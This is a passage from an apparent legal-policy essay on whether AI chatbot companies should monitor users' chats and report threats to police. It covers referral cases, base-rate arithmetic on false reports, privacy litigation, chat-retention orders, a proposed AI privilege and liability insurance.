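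Such a rule has three advantages. Companies are not liable for failing to predict violence, which trained psychiatrists also predict badly. They do not have to search everyone's conversations for a few dangerous people. The duty falls on the company best able to act, because someone there has already identified a specific user. Lior's proposal for a duty limited to flagged conversations has the same advantages.

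But it would also change how companies organize their reviews. Courts normally treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, but it is much less clear whether they would treat a classifier's score the same way. A company could therefore replace its reviewers with an AI model that reads flagged chats, bans some accounts and sends no human a summary. Many users would welcome having fewer strangers read their private thoughts, but nobody would be able to recommend calling the police. Lior's version would close this gap by treating the software's flag as enough.

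A company that kept its reviewers would instead have an incentive to refer every borderline case to the police. After Tumbler Ridge, a reviewer who recommends a report creates a document that plaintiffs may later quote, and a manager who rejects the recommendation risks becoming the subject of a lawsuit. Referring all such cases is the easiest way to avoid both risks. It would probably have brought Van Rootselaar to the RCMP's attention, along with an unknown number of people who were angry, ill or writing fiction.

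The stalking case is different because the company did not need to monitor anyone to learn about the danger. A duty to investigate credible complaints from outsiders would not require monitoring other users' conversations, and a company could not escape it by turning off its classifiers. The company would have to guard against false complaints, since a stalker could also report his victim to get her account closed. An employee could usually check the complaint against the reported user's chats before acting, which would intrude on one person's privacy for a specific reason. Such a duty would have helped Doe, but not the people of Tumbler Ridge or Florida State unless someone who knew the attackers had complained to OpenAI first.

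A duty to discover danger would cover more of these cases and remove the incentive not to look, but courts would have to decide how much monitoring is enough. Joshi's lawyers can argue that a better classifier would have caught the gunman, and after almost any attack someone will be able to find messages that look ominous in hindsight. To protect itself from such claims, a company would have to scan more conversations and keep them longer, including those of millions of users who will never hurt anyone.

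## Reporting users to the police: OpenAI's and Anthropic's referrals in 2026

Judge Corley has not yet decided whether OpenAI had to report Van Rootselaar, but OpenAI and Anthropic already report users to the police on their own initiative. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Anthropic has not published a total, but journalists have described three of its referrals since August. Two of the reported users said they had been joking, and the third said she used Claude as a diary.

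### Anthropic's known referrals

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user in San Francisco wrote that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company banned his account and notified the police the following Tuesday morning, telling officers that he intended to kill its employees. He told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. Police had not arrested him by September 4.

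Anthropic cited internal policy in refusing to show the police the man's messages, according to Daniel Boguslaw (2026) in The American Prospect. Boguslaw objects that the company reported the man for his words and then withheld the evidence. The refusal protected his other conversations, and officers could still have asked a judge for a warrant. But it's hard to tell a joke from a threat without reading the message, and the officers had to rely on a description from the company whose staff he had allegedly threatened.

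In the Florida case, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude before dawn on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning she wrote that she had a new gun and, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), called the situation a "last chance". According to her arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and told law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Anthropic has not commented on the case, so this account comes from the investigators.

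The third referral concerned a South Korean man in his 40s who, frustrated with Claude's answers, threatened on November 24 to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. The company immediately told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help, according to Moon's *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (2026). Officers traced his internet address and searched his apartment for explosives on December 2, with a tactical unit on standby, but found nothing. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the police had closed the case, while Moon wrote that they were still considering whether he could face charges.

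Anthropic was the target in San Francisco and South Korea, so those two cases are poor evidence that fear of lawsuits by strangers drives referrals. Any employer would call the police about a man who said he had a rifle and meant to kill its chief executive, and California has required most employers to plan for workplace violence since 2024. Brinsa adds that, within days of the San Francisco threat, guards in the company's lobby stopped a man who said someone was going to kill one of its executives. Only the Florida case resembles Tumbler Ridge, because the people allegedly threatened had no connection to the company.

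Anthropic made all three referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the first lawsuits over it. The main lawsuits over chatbots and violence target OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, so Anthropic may have learned from a competitor's legal trouble. It may equally have wanted to avoid a death, or bad press like OpenAI's.

### The criminal charge in Florida

*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that prosecutors charged the Florida woman on September 30 under a state law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The charge is a second-degree felony, and she faces up to 15 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). Booking records list a $10,000 bond. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant enters a plea, for November 2.

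The law applies to a threat that someone sends "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A threat in a chat with Claude might qualify because Anthropic's employees can read it, while one in a paper diary that stays in a drawer would not. The monitoring that detected her words may therefore also make them a crime.

She may also have a constitutional defense. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must show that the speaker at least recklessly disregarded the risk that others would find the words threatening. Someone who believed that only a machine would read her messages could say she never considered that risk. This defense gets weaker as people learn that companies read flagged chats. Lee County Sheriff Carmine Marceno has warned users that they are "never truly anonymous". Police in South Korea are considering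 a similar question, since the man there made his threat to a chatbot rather than posting it publicly.

A conviction would turn a report made for safety reasons into a way of punishing people for what they confided to a chatbot. Anthropic cannot control this after making the referral, because prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

### OpenAI's 200 referrals

OpenAI gave its figure in a post on October 30, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post did not break the referrals down by place or outcome. The post also gave no number for an earlier quarter, so readers cannot tell from the total whether OpenAI became more willing to report users after Tumbler Ridge. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) makes the same criticism.

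OpenAI now seems to contact the police about users' chats more often than governments ask it for them, even excluding its reports of child abuse images. It made more than 200 referrals in three months, or about 67 a month. According to OpenAI, governments made 146 requests for the contents of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, or about 24 a month. The two figures cover different periods, though, and a referral doesn't necessarily include the messages themselves.

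OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymized examples and "relevant data". The most useful data would be how many referrals led to an arrest, to medical help or to nothing. The October post linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference, but two successes are little evidence of how the other 200 or so referrals turned out.

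The post also announced several safeguards, which OpenAI said would start to roll out within weeks:

- ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.
- It will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence.
- It will be able to end a chat automatically if the user is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly.
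- Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

Since July, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. It is working on a similar notice for when it pauses an account.

Most of these changes don't require an employee to read anything. They resemble the remedies that plaintiffs seek in design claims. OpenAI announced them eight weeks after 30 more people sued over Tumbler Ridge and 16 days after eight state attorneys general sued, but it may have started working on them before those suits.

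### What the companies' policies allow

The companies' published tests for going to the police differ in how certain and how close the danger must be.

| Policy | Test | Must harm be imminent? | Danger to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement of April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes, but the user need not mention a target, means or time | Not covered for adults |
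| Anthropic's privacy policy | Disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property | No | Covered |
| Anthropic's policy on government requests | Emergency in which prompt disclosure may help avert physical harm or death | Yes | Not excluded |
| Google's policy on government requests | Reasonable belief that disclosure can prevent death or serious physical harm | Not stated | Covered, with suicide prevention as an example |

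Anthropic's two policies are hard to reconcile. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse next month would meet the standard for disclosure in the privacy policy but not the one in the policy on government requests, which was written mainly for cases where officials ask first. The privacy policy took effect on September 10, between the San Francisco and Florida referrals. Google's wording also appears in a policy about government requests and covers all its services, so it gives little indication of when Google would report a Gemini user on its own initiative. Meta's rules for Facebook are similarly general, referring to working with law enforcement when there is a genuine risk of physical harm.

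OpenAI says that it notifies the police when a case meets its test for referral, while Anthropic and Google say only that they may disclose information. A plaintiff can quote OpenAI's promise against it, but a policy that only permits disclosure is much less useful to a plaintiff.

Such a policy is also of little use to users. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies do not explain who decides whether to report a user, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to the conversations that staff read but do not report. He does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in San Francisco or Florida. OpenAI describes its review in more detail than Anthropic, but it has not published the "structured criteria" that its investigators use.

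### How many reports would be mistaken

Even very accurate software would produce many false positives, because so few users are about to attack anyone. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, of whom 90 will commit serious violence in the coming year. The software catches half of the 90 and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of everyone else:

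- true reports: 90 × 0.5 = 45;
- false reports: about 900,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 9,000.

If the company reported everyone the software flagged, about 1 report in 200 would be about someone who was going to commit serious violence. For half the reports to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than 1 in 20 million harmless users.

Human review would help a great deal. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false flags and kept 80% of the true ones, the company would report 36 dangerous people and 450 harmless ones, so about 1 in 14 of the people reported would be dangerous. But employees would have to read the private conversations of about 9,000 harmless people, and they would dismiss the flags on nine dangerous people.

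The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 90 users are dangerous. At the world's average homicide rate, 900 million people would commit tens of thousands of killings a year. Most killers probably never discuss their plans with a chatbot, but if 9,000 users were dangerous and the software still caught half of them, a third of the reports would be about dangerous users. A report can also be useful if the user was never going to commit serious violence, for example if the police find someone in a mental health crisis or stop a stalker.

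At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. It must therefore be much more selective than the company in the example, whose software alone would generate more than 9,000. Even if OpenAI's 800 referrals included all 90 dangerous users, nearly nine in ten would still be about other people.

### What a wrongly reported user can suffer

Police searched the Korean man's home over what he called a joke. Much worse can happen when officers arrive expecting violence. In 2017, a caller falsely told police in Wichita, Kansas, that a man had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. An officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who came to the door unarmed and had nothing to do with the call. In 2019, a neighbor in Fort Worth, Texas, asked police to check on a house whose front door was open, and an officer shot Atatiana Jefferson through a window.

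Most welfare checks end without injury, but the United States keeps no national count of them, so nobody can calculate the risk of death per visit. The risk is probably higher for people a chatbot company is likely to report. About one in five people killed in police shootings had shown signs of mental illness, according to a Washington Post database, and officers who have just read a threat will expect a weapon.

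There is also little evidence on the benefits. Facebook said in 2018 that its suicide detection software had helped first responders to reach about 3,500 people in a year. It did not publish what happened to them afterward, so the figure can't show how many visits saved a life and how many frightened someone who was safe.

### What the user can recover

A wrongly reported user has few promising claims against the company.

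A defamation claim requires a false statement. A company that forwards a user's actual messages has reported something true, even if it misread them. A claim is more plausible if the company misdescribed the messages, for example by calling a joke a plan. But California protects people who report others to the police unless they knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and Florida requires proof of malice. An employee who honestly took a joke seriously would be protected in both states.

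The Stored Communications Act lets users sue over an unlawful disclosure, with minimum damages of $1,000. Users can rely on the Act only if it covers chatbots, and a disclosure is lawful if the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency. Suing for breach of contract is also difficult because the privacy policy usually permits the disclosure, and terms of service often cap damages at a small amount.

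The user can also sue the police. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), officers checked on a man whose wife feared he was suicidal, then took his guns from his home without a warrant while he was at a hospital. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the police's general role in helping the public does not justify entering a home without a warrant. Officers can still enter in an emergency, and a company's warning helps them argue that there was one. Officers are also often immune from damages unless earlier decisions had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Wichita agreed to pay $5 million over Finch's death, but a person who suffers only a search and some distress may recover nothing.

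OpenAI lets users appeal a ban. An appeal can restore an account, but it cannot take back a report that the police already have.

### When a company will report

A company can expect to pay little for a false report and possibly a great deal for a missed one. A simple model shows how this affects its decision. Let p be the probability that the user will commit serious violence, M the company's cost if it stays silent and an attack follows, and F its cost if it reports a harmless person. Silence has an expected cost of p × M, and reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The company saves money by reporting when

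p > F/(F + M).

The table applies this rule to invented figures.

| Whose costs | M | F | Report when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that expects to be liable | $50 million | $1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Society | $50 million | $20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Company that owes no duty | $100,000 | $1,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The second row includes burdens on the user and the police, such as fear, legal fees and officers' time. In the third row, the company would lose only $100,000 from a missed attack, mainly through bad publicity.

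A company that expects to be liable would report a user with a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing an attack, although society would be better off if it did not. Liability causes too many reports in this case because the company bears only a twentieth of the harm from a false report. If the user's chance were 1 in 200, the average among those flagged in the earlier example, society would be better off with a report. A company facing liability would make one, but a company that owed no duty would not. Neither rule reliably produces the right decision, and the size of each error depends on figures that nobody has measured.

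The model assumes that every report about a dangerous user prevents the attack. If the police would prevent only one attack in ten, society should multiply M by 0.1, which raises its threshold to about 1 in 250. The company's threshold hardly changes, because reporting the user largely protects it from a lawsuit whether or not the police stop him. The gap between the two thresholds therefore grows from a factor of 20 to 200. Liability can thus encourage reports that protect the company more than they protect potential victims.

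The model also treats each report separately. In practice, thousands of weak reports could lead the police to pay less attention to the strong ones, so each false report would do more harm as the total grew. And the model gives the company only two choices, when it could also end the chat, ban the account or alert a parent. Those options are often better for a user with a low but worrying p.

The most doubtful assumption is that a company knows p. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at the same company read the same messages and reached very different conclusions.

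OpenAI's behavior doesn't fit the first row well. A company with a threshold of 1 in 50,000 would report every user flagged in the earlier example and many more, yet OpenAI makes only about 800 referrals a year. With M at $50 million, each false report would have to cost OpenAI about $250,000 before it became reluctant to report a user with a 1 in 200 chance. OpenAI may be that worried about losing users' trust. It may also expect to win its argument that it owes no duty, which would make M much lower, or its managers may simply care about privacy. We can't tell between these explanations from the total number of referrals.

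### The effect on everyone else

Users who are never reported may still become more guarded. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell abruptly after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. Reading them was legal, and almost none of the readers can have been under investigation. This is decent evidence that surveillance discourages harmless behavior, although a general change in readers' interests could explain part of the fall. Reading an encyclopedia is also different from confiding in a chatbot. Ford's experiment on medical confidentiality is a closer comparison, and it points the same way.

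Even if fear of being reported deterred users only slightly, the total harm could outweigh the harm to people the company wrongly reports. In the base-rate example, 9,000 false reports at $20,000 each would cost society $180 million. The total would be the same if knowing that an employee might report them cost each of the 900 million users 20 cents a year. Some of the conversations they avoided would have been harmful. A company deciding whether to refer one alarming user has little reason to count this cost, because a single referral rarely changes how other users behave. The effect builds up as cases like the Florida arrest make the news.

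## Lawsuits over collecting, keeping and disclosing chats

Lawsuits over deaths give AI companies reasons to learn more about their users and to tell others what they find. Users can also sue over what a company does with their chats, which should discourage both, but these privacy suits have been much weaker so far. A copyright case had the clearest effect on how long OpenAI kept chats, and for several months it forced the company to keep conversations that users had deleted.

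### The New York Times and the deleted chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them almost word for word. The newspaper and other publishers in the case wanted to see ChatGPT's answers to find out how often this happened. OpenAI was deleting some of those answers, often because users had asked it to.

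On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order included temporary chats, which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days. It did not affect business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their chats, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

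OpenAI objected that the order made it abandon "long-standing privacy norms". District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on June 26, according to MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025). He suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, as *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reported. He may have been right about the agreement, but few users probably expected a newspaper's copyright claim to stop them from deleting personal conversations.

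In October 2025 the court approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside.

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of chats. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work, arguing that 99.99% were irrelevant to the case, which would leave about 2,000. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 and rejected the argument that handing over the chats would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT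 creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

The judges had reason to include the other chats, because measuring how often ChatGPT copies articles requires also counting the answers that copy nothing, and those answers may help decide whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. But removing names protects users only partly, since someone who mentions a rare illness, a job and a small town may still be recognizable. OpenAI was defending both its users' interests and its own interest in keeping possible evidence of copying from the people suing it.

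### How a stored chat becomes evidence

In American federal courts, each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant records it controls if the burden is proportionate. The users who wrote the chats are not parties to the suit, and usually nobody consults them. A judge can limit who reads the records, but a company can be sure it will never have to produce a chat only if it never stored it.

Stored chats can also hurt the company. The Raines rely on 377 flagged messages, and Judge Corley has ordered the release of passages from the conversations of Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But OpenAI also depends on these records for its defense, because without them it could not say how often ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help or refused Van Rootselaar's requests.

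A company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records. The publishers have asked for sanctions against OpenAI, alleging that it destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the *Times* sued, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. They say it took them 11 months to find out. Frequent deletion therefore protects a company best if it starts well before anyone sues. It is too late for OpenAI to do this, at least for chats relevant to the dozens of suits it already faces.

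### The class action over children's data

On October 13, 2026, a Hawaii mother sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the girl first asked ChatGPT about dinner and homework, but later shared selfies because she was worried about acne and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her mother alleges that ChatGPT's memory and follow-up questions encouraged such disclosures.

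OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but according to the complaint, a child only has to give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue". The plaintiffs cite a California statute under which a minor's claim that a parent has consented does not count as consent. They also argue that another statute makes the whole agreement void, including its arbitration clause, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) explains. That matters because arbitration clauses often prevent users from suing as a group. The argument looks doubtful, though, since a federal appeals court rejected a similar one about Facebook's terms in 2015.

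The mother wants to represent everyone in the United States who accepted the terms while under 18 and then typed anything. She asks for a share of OpenAI's equity, or its value in cash, in proportion to how much each child wrote. Her lawyers compare OpenAI to a thief who makes wine from stolen grapes and has to pay for the wine. It would be very hard to calculate how much one child's chats added to the value of the company, which the complaint puts at more than $1 trillion.

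EdTech Law Center represents both these children and Emma, the 13-year-old whose lawyers fault Google for not alerting her parents or school. The two positions are compatible, because a company that obtained a parent's genuine consent would also know whom to alert. But the company would first have to identify both the parent and the child, so a teenager could no longer ask an embarrassing question anonymously.

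### The state attorneys general

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, these eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and without taking adequate steps to find out which users were children.

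OpenAI could respond to the first charge by watching teenagers' conversations more closely, and to the second by collecting less from them. It could do some of both, for example by scanning teenagers' chats for danger but not training models on them. Either way, it would have to learn more about every user's age.

States have several advantages over bereaved families. Under consumer protection law, a state can often win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. It can usually seek a penalty for each violation, and no arbitration clause binds it because it never accepted OpenAI's terms. This approach had already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But the 2023 litigation against Meta included 42 attorneys general, while only eight, seven of them Republicans, sued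 OpenAI in October.

A suit over misleading claims also gives a company a reason to say less, because a state can test each detail OpenAI publishes about its safeguards and call it false. OpenAI could reduce that risk by making its safeguards work or by describing them vaguely. Vague descriptions take less work, but they leave users knowing less about who reads their chats.

OpenAI responded to the states by pointing to its protections for young people, including ChatGPT for Teens. It had launched that product in August, after Florida sued and in the same month that Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers. The eight suits followed two months later, although OpenAI may already have known that more states were preparing to sue. Days before those suits, the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called on OpenAI to pause the product because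 tests had found safety problems. OpenAI disputed the findings.

### Wiretapping claims

The federal Wiretap Act and the California Invasion of Privacy Act restrict secretly listening to other people's conversations. A chatbot company can argue in its defense that it takes part in the conversation and so cannot be eavesdropping. Plaintiffs therefore tend to accuse the company of letting somebody else listen.

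In May 2026, Saje Lim sued OpenAI over tracking code on ChatGPT's website that allegedly sent users' queries to Meta and Google (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026)). Amargo Couture filed a similar suit eight days later. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Couture's suit, arguing that its terms and privacy policy told her it might disclose her prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). Couture's amended complaint quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day (Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026)). The plaintiff in a similar case against Perplexity, an AI search company, withdrew it.

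Courts have said more about related technology. Farley and Saladrigas (2026) discuss two of the rulings below in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, and Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) covers the pharmacy case.

| Case | Allegation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | An AI vendor analyzed customers' calls to a business | November 2025: the California claim goes ahead, because the vendor could use the data for its own purposes |
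| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | A phone provider used AI to transcribe and analyze calls to dental clinics | January 2026: the judge dismisses the federal claim, because the analysis was part of the provider's ordinary business |
| The Express Scripts case | An online pharmacy let Meta collect health information | June 2026: the California claim goes ahead |
| *Thele v. Google* | Google switched on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet | July 2026: the judge dismisses the suit for lack of concrete harm, but lets the plaintiffs amend it |

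None of these rulings is about a user's conversation with a chatbot, but the dental case is encouraging for companies that monitor chats for safety. A provider could argue that it needs to look for threats to run a chatbot responsibly, just as the phone provider needed to analyze calls to deliver its service. That argument would be harder to make for sending queries to an advertising company, and the judge distinguished the dental case from cases about targeted advertising.

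### Why privacy claims are usually weaker than death claims

Consent is often the first problem for privacy plaintiffs because, unlike parents who sue over a child's death, most of them clicked to accept terms that mention disclosure. Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says* reports that a California judge said Meta's terms would be "controlling" in a suit over Facebook users' voiceprints. Consent is a weaker defense against children. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Consumers Win Final Order Advancing Kids' Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that another judge let most claims over TikTok's collection of children's data proceed in November 2025. For adults, a company can often make disclosure easier to defend by adding a sentence to its privacy policy, though this doesn't reduce how often it discloses their data.

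Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could recover damages for the false alerts because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the bureau's files.

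By the same reasoning, a user whose chat reached a stranger has a much better case than one whose chat only went through a classifier. The lawyer Vivian Wen explains that the judge in *Thele* dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs described what Gemini could have read but not what it did read. Some judges apply the rule less strictly. The judge in the dental case accepted that secret listening was an injury in itself, but dismissed the claim on other grounds. State courts can also set their own rules about injury.

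If *TransUnion* governs, a company risks little by scanning everyone's chats and more by telling someone what it found. Suits over deaths also add little risk to scanning itself, but they make it dangerous to find a threat and stay silent. A company facing both kinds of suit therefore has little legal reason to scan less. The two pressures conflict mainly over whether to alert a parent or the police, where the possible damages for a death are usually far larger than those for a privacy violation.

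A single privacy violation rarely leads to a large award because the harm is hard to price. A jury may award millions for a child's death, but much less for a stranger reading someone's essay plan. Statutory damages can raise the award by setting a sum in advance. California's wiretapping law allows $5,000 per violation, and Couture seeks the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day under the federal law, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google*. If 1 million Californians each won $5,000, the company would owe $5 billion, 100 times the cost of a missed attack in the earlier example.

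Few class actions come near such sums. The plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that one trial can fairly decide everyone's claim, which is difficult if some users knew about the practice and others did not. Users who accused Google of secretly collecting their data through its Chrome browser failed to win class status and continued their claims individually, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*. Many of the cases that survive settle for a small fraction of the theoretical maximum. Companies can still lose at trial, as Meta did in August 2025, when a San Francisco jury found that it had violated California's wiretapping law by collecting data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app.

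These privacy suits also have little to do with safety monitoring. OpenAI could remove every tracking code from its website and still read as many flagged chats as before. In the closest case, from September 2026, two users objected to "strangers" at outside companies reviewing chats (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). That month, the news site 404 Media had reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors saw no usernames but could see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user. Although they were checking the quality of answers, a ruling against OpenAI could still make it more careful about who reviews chats for danger.

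### Deleting, local processing and encryption

A company can reduce its risk of privacy suits by deleting chats sooner, which leaves fewer for hackers to steal or courts to demand. But it would also find it harder to notice a crisis that builds over months, as Adam Raine's did. The company could delete ordinary chats quickly and keep the flagged ones, but it would then be storing the chats its users had at their worst moments.

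The company could also let the model run on the user's own phone or computer. It would then hold no chats and could not ignore a threat that never reached it, though it might still be liable for what the model wrote. The device could show a helpline or send an alert that a parent had set up, without an employee seeing the chat. The main drawback is that the most capable models are far too large for a phone.

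Encryption is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app. A messaging app can carry text that only the sender and recipient can read, but a chatbot has to process the unencrypted text to answer it. Some services, including Confer from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, run the model in protected hardware designed to keep their own staff from reading the chats.

In November 2025, while fighting the demand for 20 million chats, OpenAI said it planned to encrypt conversations so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would still look for danger and might pass the most serious cases to a small team of reviewers. Of the privacy measures here, this one has the closest link in time to a lawsuit, but it was only a plan, and announcing it also helped OpenAI's public case against the *Times*. The exception for serious cases is sensible, but it means OpenAI would keep some way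 of opening a chat. Once a reviewer had read a threat, OpenAI would be in the same legal position as it was in June 2025.

A company that encrypted everything with no such exception would avoid that problem, but plaintiffs might accuse it of wilful blindness. It could defend itself more convincingly if it had encrypted chats from the start than if it started just after its reviewers' notes appeared in court.

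### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025, after Wang's order, Sam Altman suggested that society might need a legal "AI privilege", like those for lawyers and doctors. A privilege lets someone keep a communication out of court, while a professional's duty of confidentiality restricts what the professional may tell anyone. A privilege alone might have kept the 20 million chats from the publishers, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from reading them or calling the police.

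Users currently have much less protection. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of New York held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them. A clause that permits a referral can therefore also weaken a user's claim in court that their chats are confidential.

Critics reply that the privilege would protect OpenAI as well as its users. It would stop the publishers from checking whether ChatGPT had copied their articles, and the Tumbler Ridge families from showing what ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar. A patient who sues a doctor can give up the privilege and use the medical records, and the Raines could probably do the same on their son's behalf. But the people Van Rootselaar shot could not give up her privilege for her.

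Legislators could address much of this by giving the privilege to the user alone and adding exceptions, which existing privileges also have. For example, a client who sues a lawyer for malpractice cannot keep the relevant conversations secret. When the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), it indicated that the privilege must give way if only a therapist's disclosure can prevent serious harm.

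The hardest exception to draft would be for lawsuits about what the chatbot did. If it covered all of these suits, the *Times* could still demand 20 million strangers' chats, because it alleges that ChatGPT copied its articles. If it covered only the chats of people involved in the dispute, the Tumbler Ridge families could see Van Rootselaar's conversations, but the publishers would have no good way to measure how often ChatGPT copies their work.

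## Insurers and AI liability

Most companies buy liability insurance. The insurer pays for lawyers and covers damages up to a limit, so it also wants fewer claims. An insurer that covered a chatbot company against lawsuits could press it to read more chats, report more users or delete records sooner. So far, though, many insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their policies altogether.

### How insurance can change a company's conduct

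Insurance can make a company careless because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider could cut its yearly chance of a $50 million judgment from 30% to 10% by paying reviewers $5 million a year to read flagged chats. Expected damages would fall by 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million a year, so an uninsured company would save money by hiring the reviewers. If insurance paid everything above the first $2 million, the reviewers would save the company only 0.2 × $2 million = $400,000 a year, which is less than they cost.

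The insurer can fix this by discounting the premium. If the company hired the reviewers, the insurer's expected payments would fall by 0.2 × $48 million = $9.6 million, so it could afford the discount of more than $4.6 million needed to persuade the company. But it would have to check that the reviewers exist and that they reduce the risk as much as the company claims.

An insurer can also require a safeguard as a condition of cover, audit the company before insuring it, or refuse to cover it. Refusal can have drastic effects, as in 2010, when the small city of Maywood, California, disbanded its police department after losing its liability cover. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017), by the legal scholar John Rappaport, describes how insurers press police departments to rewrite their policies and retrain officers. Many of the largest cities pay their own claims, so insurers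 have much less influence over them.

The insurer often controls the defense of a lawsuit, including the decision to settle. It may prefer a quick, private settlement when the company would rather fight for a ruling that it owed no duty.

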